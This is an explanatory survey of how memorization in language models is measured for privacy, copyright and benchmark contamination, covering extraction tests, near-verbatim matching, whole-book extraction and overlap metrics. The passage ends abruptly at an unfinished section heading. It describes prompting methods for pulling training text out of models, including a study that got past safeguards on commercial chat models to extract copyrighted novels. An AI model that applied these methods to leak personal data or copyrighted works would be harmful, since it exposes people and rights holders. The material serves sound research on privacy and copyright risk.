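# Measuring memorization in language models for privacy, copyright and benchmark contamination

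## What memorization is and which claims are made about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the training data. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how probable each possible continuation is. Much of what the weights encode is general, such as grammar or facts that thousands of documents repeat. But the weights also give the exact wording of certain passages from the training data an unusually high probability, and the model sometimes reproduces these passages word for word. Machine learning researchers call this memorization. The term describes a property of the weights and does not imply any likeness to human memory.

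Researchers measure memorization for three main reasons. The web documents that models train on contain personal data, so a model may give a stranger somebody's email address or date of birth. They also contain copyrighted books and newspaper articles, which a model may copy into its answers. Finally, they contain benchmarks, the published question sets that developers use to compare models, so a model may score well because it trained on the answers. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) treats these as one family of risks and introduces pairs of models for studying them together. The standard model in each pair trained on an ordinary English corpus. The perturbed model trained on the same corpus plus book passages, biographies and benchmark questions. The researchers chose at random how many times to insert each of these, from 0 to 256. Apart from noise in training, any difference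 between the two models on an inserted text is an effect of the insertion.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 English words. Given some tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

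Take the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, in which the Dursleys of Privet Drive declare themselves "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Let everything up to "normal," be the prefix, the part that goes into the model as a prompt, and let the last four words be the suffix. The generation probability of the suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the text before it:

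P(suffix | prefix) = P(thank | prefix) × P(you | prefix, thank) × P(very | …) × P(much | …)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained on the novel gives these four tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99, for a product of about 0.84. A second model that never trained on the novel might give them 0.02, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.98, for a product of about 0.0056. Nearly all of the difference comes from "thank" and "very". Any competent model of English gives "much" a high probability after "thank you very", so that token provides almost no information about the training data.

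Loss expresses the same thing on another scale. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. In the example, the loss is about 0.04 for the first model and 1.30 for the second. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights to lower the loss on the training data, so text from that data tends to have lower loss than comparable text from elsewhere.

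The weights supply only probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so on a given machine the same prompt yields the same output every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, often from only the few dozen most probable. Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the probabilities stay fixed once training ends and that variation between answers comes from the decoding. With greedy decoding, the first model in the example prints the suffix every time and the second never does. With sampling, the first prints it about 84 times in 100 and the second about once in 180.

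If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With enough attempts, even a model that never trained on the book is likely to produce a short, idiomatic phrase from it. At p = 0.0056, about 535 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing "thank you very much".

### Why repeated text stays

Each time a model trains on a text, its weights shift slightly towards predicting it. Another copy shifts them the same way again, while the rest of the corpus shifts them in other directions. Repeating a passage in the training data makes it disproportionately more common in a model's output. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from several models and counted how often each training sequence appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the training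 data appeared on average about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, which hardly ever appeared. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights, which is small by present standards, but the results of the later controlled experiments are consistent with this finding.

Those experiments also show that memorization depends on more than the number of copies. Wei and colleagues put the same texts into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion, and the model trained on the larger corpus memorized them more weakly at the same number of copies. The model with 8 billion weights memorized texts from fewer copies than the one with 1 billion. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization in the finished model, while texts from the last quarter left more than texts spread over the whole run. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that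 well-trained models also memorize ordinary sentences more readily than the same tokens in shuffled order. The Dursley sentence is grammatical, famous and presumably widespread on the web, and they report that most models with around 7 billion weights have memorized it.

### From privacy attacks to lawsuits and benchmarks

The methods began as attacks on privacy. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from 2017. Between 2019 and 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others turned to recovering the text itself. Their 2021 attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generated a large amount of text, scored each piece with a membership inference method, and kept the pieces most likely to be copies. It recovered hundreds of training sequences. Kandpal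 and colleagues later traced most of that success to duplicates in the training data. A model trained after repeated passages were removed emitted about 20 times less training text.

Copyright lawyers began using the term "memorization" in December 2023, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and alleged that GPT models had memorized its articles. The complaint showed GPT-4 continuing the opening of an article for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, point out that almost all the earlier research had concerned privacy, and this purpose affected how memorization was measured. They quote Carlini saying that, for privacy, he cared more about an irrefutable lower bound than about a best estimate. A lower bound can prove that leakage happens, but it is less useful to a court that wants to know how much of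 a novel a model contains.

Benchmark designers also use these techniques to check whether models have trained on test problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for certain tasks in this widely used test of software repair, every frontier model the company examined could reproduce either the reference fix or details of the problem's wording. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models had trained on some of the problems, and stopped reporting the score.

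### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation, reconstruction

The three fields did not start with a shared vocabulary, and Cooper and Grimmelmann make the clearest attempt to supply one. They define a model as having memorized a specific piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Reconstruction means obtaining the copy by any method, including technical work on the weights. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user intentionally obtains the copy by prompting. Regurgitation is output that copies training data, whether or not the user wanted it. For example, someone who types half of the Dursley sentence to see whether the model will finish it is attempting extraction. If a pupil asks for a story about a smug suburban family and the model produces that sentence, the model has regurgitated it.

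On this account, memorization occurs in the weights during training, while extraction and regurgitation occur later, when the model generates output. This distinction answers OpenAI's defence that the *Times* had manipulated the model into copying. Manipulation may explain why the model produced a passage, but a prompt that contains only the start of an article cannot be the source of the hundreds of words that follow.

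*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses *reconstruction* in a nearly opposite sense, to describe a model completing a stereotyped pattern, such as a list of numbered chapters. A model can produce a perfect copy this way even if the sequence was never in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training sequence as memorized when the model gives it unusually high probability. This definition mostly picks out the same texts as one based on extraction, but it also covers passages that nobody could ever obtain by sampling.

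### Six claims about one sentence

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate six claims that people often run together.

| Claim | What it asserts of the Dursley sentence |
|---|---|
| Membership | The sentence, or a near-duplicate of it, was in the training data. |
| Influence | Training on it made the finished model different from what it would otherwise have been. |
| Memorization | The weights encode this wording and give it unusually high probability. |
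| Extractability | A stated way of prompting reproduces it within a realistic number of attempts. |
| Ordinary regurgitation | It turns up in answers to people who were not looking for it. |
| Score inflation | The model does better on, say, a literature quiz because it trained on the sentence. |

Four of these claims form a chain in which extractability implies memorization, memorization implies influence, and influence implies membership. These implications hold almost by definition, because a model cannot have encoded a text it never trained on, and output counts as extraction only if it comes from what the model has encoded.

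A text can be in the training data without having a lasting influence on the model, as the Hubble texts from the first quarter of training suggest. It can also influence the model without being memorized. For example, one more novel in the corpus may improve a model's English even if the model memorizes none of its passages. To establish influence directly, a researcher has to compare the model with one that did not train on the text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) does not use definitions based on this comparison because they can require hundreds or thousands of training runs. The Hubble pairs are valuable largely because they provide the comparison without further training.

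A model can memorize much more of a text than anyone could extract from it. Cooper and colleagues computed generation probabilities for every 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* under Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and compared them with the probabilities for a later novel by the same author, which the model could not have trained on. By that standard, 68.5% of the book is memorized, but only 12.3% is extractable word for word within 100,000 queries. Some of the rest is too improbable to extract in practice. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts for a 95% chance of one success, which at a thousand queries a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with unseen text and can also be extracted within a realistic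 number of queries.

Ordinary regurgitation implies memorization for the same reason that extraction does. It need not imply extractability within a given budget, because a service with very heavy traffic makes far more attempts than any researcher. Extractability doesn't imply ordinary regurgitation either, because companies place filters between the model and the user, and few users type the first half of a copyrighted sentence. Lemley and Cooper describe the frequency of regurgitation in practice as poorly understood and name only two studies that come close to measuring it, both in limited and controlled settings.

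Score inflation implies influence, which in turn implies membership, meaning that the question was in the training data in some form, possibly reworded. But memorization does not always inflate scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that training on the answer doesn't change the score if the model would have answered correctly anyway. A change in the question's format can also prevent inflation. The Hubble researchers inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, into the training data in multiple-choice form and then posed them as fill-in-the-blank items. The perturbed model's accuracy on these items fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

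Hubble models trained on many paraphrases of a biography, but never on repeated copies of one wording, could still supply the person's details. A model can leak personal facts without memorizing any particular text, so testing for memorized wording is not enough to determine whether personal data is safe.

### When copying is not extraction, and when silence is not absence

Extraction implies memorization by definition, so the hard part is showing that an output is extraction. Under the standard definition, from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a string is extractable if it follows a certain prefix in the training data and the model produces it from that prefix with greedy decoding. The paper's example is a model that completes "My phone number is" with a number from its training data. A string can meet this definition even if the model would have produced it without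 training on that text.

A model can sometimes reproduce a text exactly without having been trained on it. Stanford AI Lab researchers found that Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in the training data, where the sequence occurred only once. An earlier checkpoint, saved before training reached that sequence, produced the same completion, so the match was not evidence that the model had memorized the list from that single exposure. A simpler example is asking a model to repeat a text it is given. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 passages written later. It succeeded on 70.1% of the former and 70.6% of the latter, so success on this task does not indicate whether the model was trained on a passage.

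Extraction is still evidence of memorization despite these cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls the inference from extraction to memorization uncontroversial in machine learning, and for long passages that is hard to dispute. Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page *Sorcerer's Stone* from only a snippet of its opening, and Lemley and Cooper see no reasonable explanation except memorization. The inference does not hold for a short, predictable phrase like "thank you very much". For passages between these extremes, it needs a matched control, a comparable text that the model never trained on, to show how much copying predictability alone would produce.

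The opposite error is to treat a failed test as proof that a model has not memorized a text. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data. Lemley and Cooper tried the procedure that had worked for *Harry Potter* on it, using prompts of various lengths, but the model wrote plausible prose about the book's hero and never came close to the book's text. The weights may still encode passages of the novel, because another prompt or decoding rule might extract them. Hubble shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data measurably lowered one model's loss on that passage, but a test for exact reproduction detected no effect until there were 16 copies.

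### False-positive rate, power and AUC

Tests mistake some members (texts that were in the training data) for non-members, and some non-members for members, so their users need a way to state how often each error happens. For example, a test might give each text a score, with higher scores for texts that look more like training data. Suppose five members score 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five non-members score 7, 5, 3, 1 and 0.

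If the test flags everything above 5.5, it catches three of the five members, so its power, the share of members it flags, is 60%. It also flags one of the five non-members, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false positive but lowers the power to 40%. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes all thresholds in one number, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The member scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5.

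A test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for finding copies of training data in a model's output, because copies are rare. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that about one in 1,000 of the 100-character stretches their models generated was a copy, so a million stretches would contain about 1,000 copies. A false-positive rate of 20% would produce roughly 200,000 false alarms. Even at 0.1%, the rate at which Kandpal and colleagues evaluated their tests, there would be about 1,000. At that rate, their best method had a power of 0.60 for heavily duplicated sequences, so a little over a third of its flags would be right if all the copies were of that kind. For sequences with a single copy in the training data, the power was 0.10, and about one flag in eleven would be right.

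The same single-copy sequences gave an AUC close to 0.5. A power of 0.10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is still a hundred times better than guessing, so a test with an AUC near chance can identify a small group of texts rather well. Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of using a particular document needs the power at a low false-positive rate. The AUC is more useful for comparing methods.

Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the number of copies in the training data. Wei and colleagues studied spiking, the deliberate insertion of test questions into training data at known rates. They used plain loss to separate inserted questions from held-out ones in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The AUC was 0.53 for questions with one copy, 0.72 for those with 16, and 1.00 for those with 64 or 256. Even the questions inserted once were members of the training data, though the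 test could barely distinguish them from held-out questions.

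## Extraction: getting a model to reproduce its training text

A low loss on a text suggests that a model trained on it, but only if there are other losses to compare it with. Extraction gives more tangible evidence, because anyone can compare the output with the original.

### Discoverable extraction

The most common form of the test, discoverable extraction, has five steps:

1. Take a 100-token passage from the model's training data.
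2. Split it into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each.
3. Give the model the prefix, with no other instructions.
4. Generate the next 50 tokens with greedy decoding.
5. Count a success if all 50 tokens match the suffix.

Researchers usually repeat this for thousands of randomly chosen passages and report the percentage of successes as the model's extraction rate. The lengths are a convention. Some studies use 32 tokens for each half, and others have tried prefixes of up to 500. The test takes little compute because each passage needs only one short generation. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that developers routinely publish such rates when they release a model. The test works best on base models, which simply continue whatever text they receive. Chat models are further trained to reply to prompts, so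 they often fail the test even on passages they have memorized.

The test's weakness is that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. Hayes and colleagues show this with a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open research model. The model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token there, the rest of the output diverged from the original, and the passage failed the test. If the model had chosen the correct token at that position, it would have produced the whole suffix, because the correct token ranked first at every later position. When the model instead samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step (a common decoding rule called top-k sampling), it produces the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

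The correct suffix was more probable as a whole than the text greedy decoding produced, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) calls the yes-or-no view brittle for the same reason.

### From one attempt to many

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with p, the probability that the model generates the suffix after the prefix. The researcher finds p by running the prefix and suffix through the model together and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual suffix tokens. This requires no sampling and takes about as much compute as one greedy test.

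Solving the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for n gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success, c:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and c = 0.95, this is −2.996 / −0.0010005, or 2,995 attempts. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but stopping there leaves a 37% chance of having had no successes. The table gives other values for a 50-token suffix. Its second column shows the probability each token would have if all 50 were equally probable.

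| Probability of the suffix | Probability per token | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.912 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.871 | 693 | 2,995 |

Even 0.001 is a high probability for 50 tokens of ordinary prose, since the model has to assign a high probability to the correct token at almost every position. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed success rates matched the predicted ones.

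Whether extraction matters when it takes many attempts depends on the text. Someone looking for a credit card number can test each candidate elsewhere, so one success in 3,000 attempts may do real harm. A reader who wants a page of a novel has no similar way to tell which of 3,000 versions is correct.

Hayes and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 passages from the Enron email archive, which the Pythia models trained on. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling with no limit on attempts extracted 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%, so greedy decoding missed more in the larger model. The gap was also wider for phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data.

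The greedy rate can also overstate what users will see. For Pythia 2.8B, a user who samples needs more than 17 attempts per passage before 1.3% of the passages have an even chance of appearing, and more than 169 before they are almost certain to appear. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same corpus, but a lower rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

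To find out how much of this could be luck, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from outside the training data. Given 500,000 attempts per email, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the suffix at least once for 4.4% of the Enron emails, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones.

### Allowing for small differences

Both measures still require an exact match, so a changed comma or a different spelling counts as a failure. They therefore miss many copies that would matter to a copyright owner or to someone whose private data has leaked. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix of one passage with probability 0.143. Greedy decoding gives a slightly different version, which has probability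 0.148, and a third version has probability 0.067. A greedy test for an exact match records a failure here, although the versions that the paper's method found have a combined probability of at least 0.716. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing some close version takes at most three attempts, compared with 20 for the exact text.

They measure closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Their main experiments allow up to five edits in a 50-token suffix. The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts within that distance.

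Calculating this sum exactly is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling is also slow, because reliably estimating a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Constrained beam search is an alternative that takes less compute. It extends the prefix with each of the 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. It then extends each of these 20 with its own 40 most probable next tokens, which makes 800 candidates, and again keeps the 20 most probable. At the last step it keeps all 800, with their exact probabilities. The researcher discards any that are more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest. A variant saves computation by dropping a candidate as soon as it can no longer finish within five edits.

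The total is a lower bound, since the search may have missed some continuations the model could produce. It should miss few with a probability of at least 0.001, because these can depart from the most likely token at no more than nine of the 50 positions, and the search concentrates on such continuations. The limit is nine because any token other than the most likely one has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5^10 is slightly less than 0.001. For one *Gatsby* passage, the method recovered 89% of the probability found by 10,000 samples, using about as much compute as 20 samples.

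Cooper and colleagues tried all four combinations of decoding and matching on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The table shows how many passages each combination extracted.

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, the extraction rate varied by a factor of four depending on the criterion for a match. The rate for articles written after the model's training stayed close to zero under every criterion, so chance matches alone do not explain the higher rates under looser criteria.

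Allowing for edits adds more extractable passages for larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, it added 76 for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. About 80% of those 1,606 passages had zero probability of an exact match under top-k sampling, so no number of attempts would have produced them word for word. Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash. The researchers suggest that the models may have trained on several editions of the novel.

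### Two hundred books, fourteen models

The studies described so far sample short passages from a large corpus. A copyright claim usually concerns one work, so *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures memorization across whole books. The researchers took 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They picked 100 at random. The other 100 included works by authors who were suing Meta, along with some famous and some obscure titles. They tested 14 models with public weights, including several generations of Meta's Llama.

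The method is probabilistic extraction with a sliding window. Each window contains a 50-token prefix followed by a 50-token suffix. The window moves forward ten characters after each test, so *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 tests. The windows overlap heavily because outsiders don't know where a developer split a book for training, and a passage may be extractable from one starting point but not from another nearby. A window counts as a success if the model gives the suffix a probability of at least 0.001 given the prefix. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one successful suffix.

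Most of the books had very little coverage in most of the models. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost completely, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim* in three models that trained on both. The minimum generation probability increases with each column.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
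|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

For 43% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B has at least a 50% chance of producing the exact text on a single attempt. Larger models generally memorize more, but not for every book. At the strictest threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Sandman Slim* is lower than that of the much smaller Pythia 12B.

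Similar models also memorize different amounts of the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows whether those two models trained on the complete book, so some of the difference may come from the data. Within the Llama series, newer models usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size. The data does not explain that difference, because all the versions tested trained on Books3.

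Low coverage is weak evidence that a model trained on a complete book. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain well-known quotations that appear on many websites, so a model could have memorized them without training on the novel itself.

Even when coverage is high, a user may not be able to get a book out of the model in one piece. Each test begins with 50 tokens of the real text, so anyone extracting a book this way would already need to have half of it. The near-exact copy of *Harry Potter* came from a separate experiment, in which Llama 3.1 70B generated the book in a single run. The researchers gave the model only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using an ordinary beam search. The only other help was a program that inserted the next chapter number, because the model tended to stop at the end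 of a chapter. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result scored 0.992 against the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same set-up produces the same copy each time. The researchers describe the case as extreme and not representative of most of the books they tested.

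### Why an average says little about one book

The extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6% across random passages from Books3. Defendants in copyright cases cite low averages like this to argue that memorization is a rare fault, but an average doesn't show how memorization is distributed among books. If all the books were the same length, a model could reach this rate by memorizing 0.6% of every book, or by memorizing 1,200 books completely and nothing from the other 198,800. In the second case, a copyright owner's position would depend heavily on whether their book was one of the 1,200.

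A random sample can't show which pattern is present unless it is very large. A sample of 10,000 passages from 200,000 books contains, on average, one passage for every 20 books, so it probably includes nothing from any particular book. The average is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change in training has reduced memorization overall. But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that the relevant question for copyright is how much of a particular book a particular model has memorized.

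### Books from commercial chat models

The sliding window requires token probabilities, which companies seldom reveal for the models they offer as a service. These models are also chat models, and companies add safeguards to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extraction still worked on four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers asked each model to continue the opening of a book word for word. If the reply resembled the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused, it reached the end of the book or they hit a fixed limit on requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to circumvent safeguards to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to comply.

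They measured recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduced in order and in near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. The table gives the best run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on each model. The costs are for the requests to continue the text.

| Model | Recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
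| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

*Harry Potter* was again an exception. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, and recall was 10% or less in most runs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel that came out in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. None of the four models got past the opening.

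These figures do not rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that extracted the most. They explicitly decline to make such comparisons. GPT-4.1's recall was low mainly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text. Even a low percentage can represent a lot of copied text. Grok 3's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3%, or about 3,700 words.

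### How the set-up changes the result

A longer prompt usually extracts more. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so testing only short prefixes would greatly understate how much of the novel it had memorized. The gains level off as the prefix grows, and some passages could not be extracted at any length tested. Further training can also make a model reproduce memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports extracting large amounts of text from books that were not used in the further training, although Cooper disputes the headline figures, partly because they count matches as short as five words.

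The decoding rule determines how the model's probabilities turn into output. A suffix with a probability of 0.001 takes thousands of attempts with sampling, but beam search can often produce a near-verbatim copy in one. Commercial services give users less control over decoding, but the settings they offer still affect extraction. Ahmed and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the recall for *Harry Potter* varied considerably.

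Longer suffixes are harder to extract because each additional token multiplies the probability of extraction by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a suffix of 50 tokens has a probability of about 0.5%, and one of 100 tokens has about 0.003%. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the suffixes when they were 10 tokens long and 0.74% when they were 50. The higher rate for short suffixes is not necessarily better evidence of memorization, since short continuations are easier to guess. Long outputs need a different success criterion, because a single wrong comma would make an exact match over a whole chapter fail. Ahmed and colleagues therefore counted blocks instead.

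The number of attempts allowed sets the lowest probability at which text still counts as extractable. Allowing up to five edits in each suffix raises the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts from 12.3% to at least 18.7%. More attempts would raise both figures, but some memorized text can't be extracted in any realistic number of attempts.

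## Text overlap: how long and how close a match must be

Every extraction result depends on an overlap metric, a rule for deciding when a model's output matches the original. Different metrics can give very different scores to the same pair of texts, so a claim that a model copied 77% of a passage means little without the metric and the minimum match length.

### Five scores for one pair of texts

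Take the last 13 words of the Dursley sentence as the original, and suppose that a model produces a slightly different version:

- Original: were proud to say that they were perfectly normal, thank you very much
- Output: were pleased to say that they were quite normal, thank you very much

The model has replaced two words. The texts still share the opening "were" and two runs of five words, "to say that they were" and "normal, thank you very much". The table gives the pair's scores on five common metrics. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens.

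| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common run | Length of the longest unbroken run of words in both texts | 5 words |
| n-gram overlap (n = 3) | Share of the original's three-word runs that also occur in the output | 6 of 11, or 55% |
| Edit distance | Smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other | 2 edits |
| ROUGE-L | Length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, relative to the length of the texts | 11 of 13, or 0.85 |
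| Coverage (minimum run of 5) | Share of the original's words that lie inside a shared run of at least five words | 10 of 13, or 77% |

The output is a close copy by edit distance and ROUGE-L. Its coverage is 77% if matches must be at least five words long, but zero if they must be at least six. Moving "normal, thank you very much" to the start of the output would lower ROUGE-L to 0.46 but leave coverage at 77%, because coverage ignores the order of the matches. The recall figures from Ahmed and colleagues are a stricter form of coverage that counts only matches in the right order.

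Metrics that allow gaps or count very short runs can give fairly high scores to texts that merely share a subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes a test in which the model had to continue the first half of each of 965 training documents. Four of the documents with raised similarity scores were only about 75 words long, and the model had written about the same topic as the original without reproducing its wording. A long Estonian medical text that appeared several times in the training data also scored high.

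A high threshold avoids most such cases but finds only the most heavily memorized works. *Apertus* (2025), a report on another family of open models, applied a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 to 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Only 22 reached it, all from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which appear many times elsewhere in the training data.

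### Output against original, training data against test set

Developers also use these metrics to compare a benchmark with their training data, without running a model. A high score in this comparison shows that a test question, or something like it, was available during training, whereas a high score between a model's output and an original shows that the model produced the text.

The rules for comparing training data with a test set are usually much looser than those for extraction. OpenAI checked GPT-4's test questions for shared strings of 50 characters, and Meta checked Llama 3's for shared runs of eight tokens. A low minimum catches partly rewritten questions, but also stock phrases. With a minimum of four words, any letter containing "thank you very much" would overlap with the Dursley sentence.

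### Why 50 tokens

For extraction, the usual minimum match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper explains that each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so the probability of a coincidental match falls sharply with length. Suppose a model has never trained on a text but has a 0.5 probability of guessing each token correctly. It would produce a given run of ten tokens about once in 1,000 attempts, and a run of 50 about once in 10^15.

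Real text is less uniform than this, so the convention needs testing on text that a model cannot have memorized. In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from the training data. Cooper and colleagues found a rate of 1.84% in the same test on articles written after the model's training. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate at that length could therefore come from ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one of the 5,000 later passages, and that passage's text turned out to have been in the training data.

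A longer suffix can also count as evidence of memorization at a lower probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token suffix needed one above about 0.000009.

The convention also worked on books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied its sliding-window test to four books published after all 14 models were trained. The only passages that passed were generic text, such as the copyright notice, and references drawn from older sources.

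Length is only a proxy for how unlikely a match is to occur by chance. The numbers from 1 to 100 take up more than 50 tokens, but almost any model can continue the list. Such output produced many false positives in the 2021 attack on GPT-2. A ten-digit phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, but a random guess has only a one in ten billion chance of being right. A privacy researcher who ignored every match below 50 tokens would therefore miss the kind of data the research is meant to protect.

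### Copies that exact matching misses

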